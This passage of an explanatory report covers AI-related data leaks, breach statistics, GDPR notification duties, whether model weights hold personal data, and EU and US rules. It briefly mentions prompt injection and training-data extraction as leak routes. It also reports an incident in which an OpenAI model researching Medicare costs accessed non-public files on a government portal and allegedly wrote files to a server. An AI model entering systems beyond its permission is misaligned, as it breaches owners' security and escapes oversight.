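Insiders who deliberately abuse their access cause a small share of breaches. Verizon put 3% of breaches in its privilege misuse category, although insiders of all kinds, including those who made mistakes, were involved in 12% of breaches in finance and insurance. In IBM's 2025 study, attacks by malicious insiders cost an average of $4.92 million, more than breaches that began any other way, and took 260 days to identify and contain. Breaches caused by an insider's error cost $3.62 million.

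Ponemon also works with DTEX, which sells employee-monitoring software, to study insider incidents. netsec.news' *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses* reports that shadow AI contributed materially to an increase in losses from non-malicious incidents. Examples include uploads to unapproved services and AI notetakers that send meeting summaries outside the company. Fewer than one in five respondents had fully integrated AI governance into their insider-risk programmes. These findings make accidental leaks a reasonable priority, but DTEX benefits commercially from that conclusion.

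### Leaks that nobody notices

The public record is strongest for leaks that leave clear traces.

| Route | Evidence outside research | What the victim might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Employee uploads | Confirmed cases, such as Eindhoven | Uploads in traffic logs, unless staff use personal devices |
| Stolen supplier credentials | Confirmed thefts, such as Drift and Fireworks AI | Unusual exports, or a warning from the supplier |
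| Open storage and weak logins | Many confirmed exposures, few confirmed thefts | Often nothing until a researcher calls |
| Malicious insiders | Court cases, such as Linwei Ding's | Transfers in logs, if someone checks them |
| Prompt injection | Mostly demonstrations on working products | Little, especially if the data leaves from a supplier's servers |
| Training-data extraction, membership inference and model inversion | Almost entirely experiments | Queries that may look like ordinary use |

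The number of known cases is not a reliable measure of how common each route is, because some breaches are harder to detect than others. Suppose that in one year thieves take data from 100 companies with stolen credentials and from another 100 through prompt injection. If the victims discover 60% of the credential breaches but only 5% of the injections, the public record will show 60 credential breaches and five injections, a 12-fold difference between two routes that are equally common.

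However, five known injections could mean that there were only eight in total and that victims discovered most of them. Leaks can go undetected, but that doesn't show that many do. Researchers and journalists also look harder for AI flaws than for stolen passwords, which can make attacks on AI look more common than they are.

Quiet thefts are especially easy to miss because companies learn of some breaches from the attackers. In IBM's 2025 study, the victims' own security teams and tools found 50% of breaches, outsiders such as researchers found 31%, and attackers revealed the other 19%. A thief who copies a chatbot's answers and never demands a ransom won't appear in that last group. Breaches in the 2026 study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain, and that average excludes breaches nobody found.

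Dragos's experiment with planted secrets partly avoided this problem because it didn't rely on victims to report thefts. It found thieves inside three inference providers that had not noticed them. This is good evidence that surveys miss some AI breaches, but three providers are too few to estimate how many.

Privacy law obliges companies to report many breaches, so regulators' records depend less on companies' willingness to take part than voluntary surveys do. But companies can report only the breaches they discover. To calculate a rate from the growing number of Danish notifications about public AI tools, the regulator would also need to know how many organisations use those tools and how many check what their staff upload.

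## Legal duties when an AI system leaks personal data

Danish organisations report chatbot uploads to their regulator because the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, requires it. If the insurer operates in the EU, it has the same duty whether a claim file leaks through an employee, a supplier or the model.

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see it without authority. Intent is irrelevant, so a claims handler who uploads medical reports to meet a deadline can cause a breach. A prompt injection that plants a false note in a claim file also counts, even if no data leaves the company. A blocked injection does not count. Neither does a flaw that researchers demonstrate only on their own test accounts, though the insurer would have to check whether anyone else had exploited it.

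### Security and notice

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the cost and the state of the art. It mentions encryption, regular testing and pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes that only someone with separate information can reverse. After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove it was adequate. After a leak through prompt injection, the insurer would therefore have to explain why an assistant that reads strangers' mail could also open medical files and send data out. It couldn't excuse the leak by saying that nobody has solved prompt injection.

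Article 33 of the GDPR gives a company 72 hours to notify its regulator after becoming aware of a personal data breach. Regulators take "aware" to mean reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, so the company can investigate briefly before the 72 hours start. Weekends count, so a company that becomes aware at 5 p.m. on a Friday has until 5 p.m. on Monday. If it doesn't have all the details by then, it can send them in stages. It doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must still keep a record of the breach.

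If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the insurer to tell them too, without undue delay. Leaking a name next to a diagnosis will usually create a high risk. The insurer doesn't have to tell them if the stolen files are encrypted and the thief lacks the key, which is another reason to encrypt conversations before storing them. A company that violates any of these three articles can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

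An insurer in the EU must also report major computer incidents to its financial supervisor under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The first report is usually due within 24 hours, so this deadline may come before the privacy one.

### Controller and processor

The GDPR divides these duties between a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The insurer is the controller of the data in its claims. An inference provider that only runs the model on the insurer's instructions is a processor, and the two need a contract that sets out what the provider may do with the data. Both must keep the data secure, but only the insurer must notify the regulator and the claimants.

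A processor that discovers a breach has to tell the controller without undue delay. The GDPR sets no number of hours for this, and regulators generally count the controller's 72-hour deadline from when the processor tells it. If an insurer's prompt passes through a router and a reseller to a host, and each company takes two days to pass on news of a theft, the insurer learns of it after six days. It can still meet its own deadline, but the claimants have gone all that time without a warning. The contract should therefore set a fixed limit, such as 24 hours, for every company in the chain.

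A provider's role depends on what it does with the data. If it uses the insurer's prompts to train its own models, it decides the purpose and becomes a controller for that use. Storing prompts to detect abuse is harder to classify, because the provider does it partly to protect itself and partly to deliver a safe service. The parties should agree on the provider's role in the contract before a breach, though a regulator can override the contract based on what the provider actually did.

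When a claims handler uploads a claim file to a personal chatbot account, the insurer remains the controller of the data in it and has to assess the breach. If the provider promptly and credibly confirmed that it had deleted the file unread, the risk would be lower and notice might be unnecessary, but the insurer has no contract that obliges the provider to confirm this.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

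In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator of a breach, and would have to do so only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk. Neither change is law yet. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

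The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept both changes to breach notices. The EU's data protection authorities also support them, according to Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes* (2026).

The extra day would help a company that discovers a breach on a Friday evening, but the higher threshold matters more. Companies would no longer have to notify regulators of breaches that carry some risk but not a high one. Breach notifications alerted Denmark's Datatilsynet to the use of public AI tools. If many of them concerned moderate risks, the regulator might have missed the pattern under the proposed rule. Companies would still have to record breaches below the threshold, but a regulator would see the records only if it asked for them.

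The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could. The Council's position keeps the present definition and adds clearer rules on pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

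Under the June draft, a recipient of pseudonymised data may sometimes treat it as no longer personal, but a processor may not. An inference provider that received the insurer's prompts with codes in place of names would therefore still have to protect those prompts as personal data.

### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

If an outsider extracts a claimant's record from an insurer's model, the insurer has to decide whether the model's weights contained personal data. European regulators have given different answers to this question.

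Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships, which the authority says do not identify anyone. It accepts that attackers have recovered training data, but argues that such attacks take too much effort to count as a means someone is reasonably likely to use. On this view, people can exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model's weights.

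In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract people's data directly from the model or that ordinary queries could produce it, even by accident. The Board said regulators should consider every means of obtaining the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and judge each model on its own evidence.

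The Board's test fits the evidence better. A compressed file holds personal data if anyone can unpack it, even though the names in it aren't readable. Experimenters have recovered most of the phone numbers and email addresses that appeared ten times in a small model's fine-tuning data. Hamburg's argument is more convincing for a person whose details appeared once in a huge collection of web text, because known attacks usually fail to recover such details.

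But the Board's test is hard to pass, because the insurer would have to show that personal data is unlikely to be extracted even about the woman with 20 letters in the fine-tuning file. Replacing names before training, or protecting each claimant with differential privacy, would be stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks.

Neither the Board's opinion nor the Hamburg paper binds a court. The opinion has more influence in practice because national regulators are expected to follow it, while the Hamburg paper is a discussion paper from one regulator.

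### A record comes out of the insurer's model

Suppose the insurer offers its fine-tuned model to the public as a chatbot. On Monday morning, a man sends the insurer a screenshot of the chatbot disclosing a stranger's name, phone number and back injury. Engineers check whether the details are real, since a model can invent a diagnosis for a real person. They also check whether the details came from the model's weights or from a document the software retrieved. At noon on Tuesday, they match the answer to a letter in the fine-tuning file and find that the software had retrieved nothing. The insurer now has until noon on Friday to notify its regulator. It should also tell the claimant, because the answer revealed information about her health.

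The insurer has these duties on either view of the weights, because the answer itself contained personal data. The disagreement affects what it must do in other situations:

| Event | If the weights contain personal data | If they contain none |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals a claimant's record | Personal data breach | Personal data breach |
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody has extracted a record yet | Personal data breach, with notice unless the risk is unlikely | Theft of a trade secret |
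| A former customer validly asks for erasure | The insurer must deal with the weights, probably by repeating the fine-tuning | The insurer must erase the claim from its files and prevent answers that reveal it |
| The insurer moves the weights to another host | The host needs a processor's contract even before it runs the model | The host needs one only for prompts and answers |

The weakness of the Hamburg view is clearest when the weights are stolen. If the insurer treated the theft as a purely commercial loss and the thief later extracted 500 claims, the claimants would have had no warning. It is safer to treat a model fine-tuned on real claims as personal data unless tests and the training method give good reason not to.

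The Council's June draft also assumes that a model can hold personal data. It would require a developer that finds sensitive data, such as health records, in a model to erase it, or to prevent its disclosure if erasure is impossible or clearly disproportionate. This allowance covers only sensitive data that enters by accident despite measures to keep it out, so it would not help the insurer, which knowingly trained on data about claimants' injuries.

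### Italy's fine on OpenAI

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of a fault on 20 March 2023 that showed some ChatGPT users other people's data. It also objected to the legal basis for training, the information given to users and the lack of age checks. The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month information campaign because the company had not run one it ordered earlier.

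The Court of Rome annulled the Italian regulator's whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI should have reported the breach. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the case depended on which regulator had the power to punish the company. Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in one EU country generally answers to that country's regulator for its cross-border use of data. OpenAI had no such base at the time of the fault, so any national regulator could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days later, and Ireland's regulator recognised this as OpenAI's European base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian fine.

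The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that recognition. The court disagreed and held that an unfinished case must move to the new lead regulator. On the Garante's reading, a court would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before deciding who could investigate. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

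The court's rule is clear and spares companies from facing several regulators over the same conduct. But it also lets a company change regulators mid-case, and it left the Italian allegation unresolved three years after the fault. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the remaining questions. According to the campaign group noyb, cited by PPC Land, Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, though many were under appeal.

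The Rome judgment is the most relevant enforcement ruling of 2026 for leaks, although it did not rule on OpenAI's security. Italy also fined the company behind the chatbot Character.AI €158,000 in July over data protection and the protection of minors, according to IT之家's *Character.AI 因数据和未成年人保护问题在意大利被罚 15.8 万欧元* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced on 4 December that it has been questioning global technology companies about AI agents and model training, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026).

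### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs accessed non-public files on a government website. The site, run by Services Australia, publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Two weeks after that, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public and criticised how OpenAI had handled it.

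The official accounts differ on what the model did. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese called the event a hack and said the model had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that allegation in late September, and OpenAI's published account did not confirm it. Both sides said they had no evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records.

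OpenAI may not have caused all of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays within the government too.

Breach notification law would probably not have required a faster warning. Australia's scheme, like the GDPR, covers personal information, and the portal held statistics. Even if the files had named patients, the duty to notify would normally have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data but did not know about the access. OpenAI knew about it but may have had no legal duty to report it. A processor's duty to warn its customer would not have applied, because OpenAI was an outsider whose model had entered the system.

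A rule could close this gap by requiring whoever runs an AI agent to warn the owner of any system the agent enters without permission, whatever the system holds. Under such a rule, Services Australia could have checked its server for unauthorised files in June.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but every state has a breach notification law. These laws usually list the data they cover, such as a name combined with a driving licence or bank account number, and many include medical information. Uber's breach through Fireworks AI involved licence data and led to state filings. A leaked chat that identifies someone only through a street, an employer and an accident might fall outside a state's list, although it would be personal data in Europe. California and New York generally allow 30 days to notify the people affected, while other states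 only forbid unreasonable delay.

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds most healthcare providers, health insurers and the suppliers that handle patient data for them, so a hospital's AI provider needs a HIPAA contract. Organizations bound by the law must tell patients about a breach within 60 days of discovering it. Someone who describes an illness to an ordinary consumer chatbot usually has no protection under HIPAA. The law generally doesn't cover motor or liability insurers either, so a medical report may have HIPAA protection at the hospital and lose it once it reaches the insurer's claims department.

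The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, for example when a provider promises not to store prompts and then stores them. It also enforces a breach notice rule for many health apps outside HIPAA. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete users' photos and the models trained on them. The agency can therefore order a company to destroy a model without first deciding whether its weights contain personal data.

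### The AI Act and NIST's profile

The EU's AI Act adds cybersecurity duties that apply whether or not personal data leaks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including attacks on confidentiality, which would cover training-data extraction. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The Council adopted the change on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

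The insurer's assistant probably does not count as high-risk if it only summarises claims and drafts letters, but a system that sets prices for individuals' life or health insurance would.

The law already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the machines that hold them, and to report serious incidents. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The duty doesn't apply to the insurer, because its fine-tuning uses far too little computing to make it the developer of a new general-purpose model.

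In the United States, NIST is writing guidance that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI in defence. The project was long known as the Cyber AI Profile but now appears as the *Cyber SI Profile*, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "artificial intelligence". NIST has published a preliminary draft and held three working sessions in April and May 2026. It planned a fuller draft for 2026, but in mid-November it was still reviewing comments.

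The profile will be voluntary even after NIST finishes it, so the insurer can ignore it without breaking the law. It could still matter in a dispute, because a customer can write it into a contract, and a European regulator judging whether security was appropriate may ask what recognised guidance the company followed.
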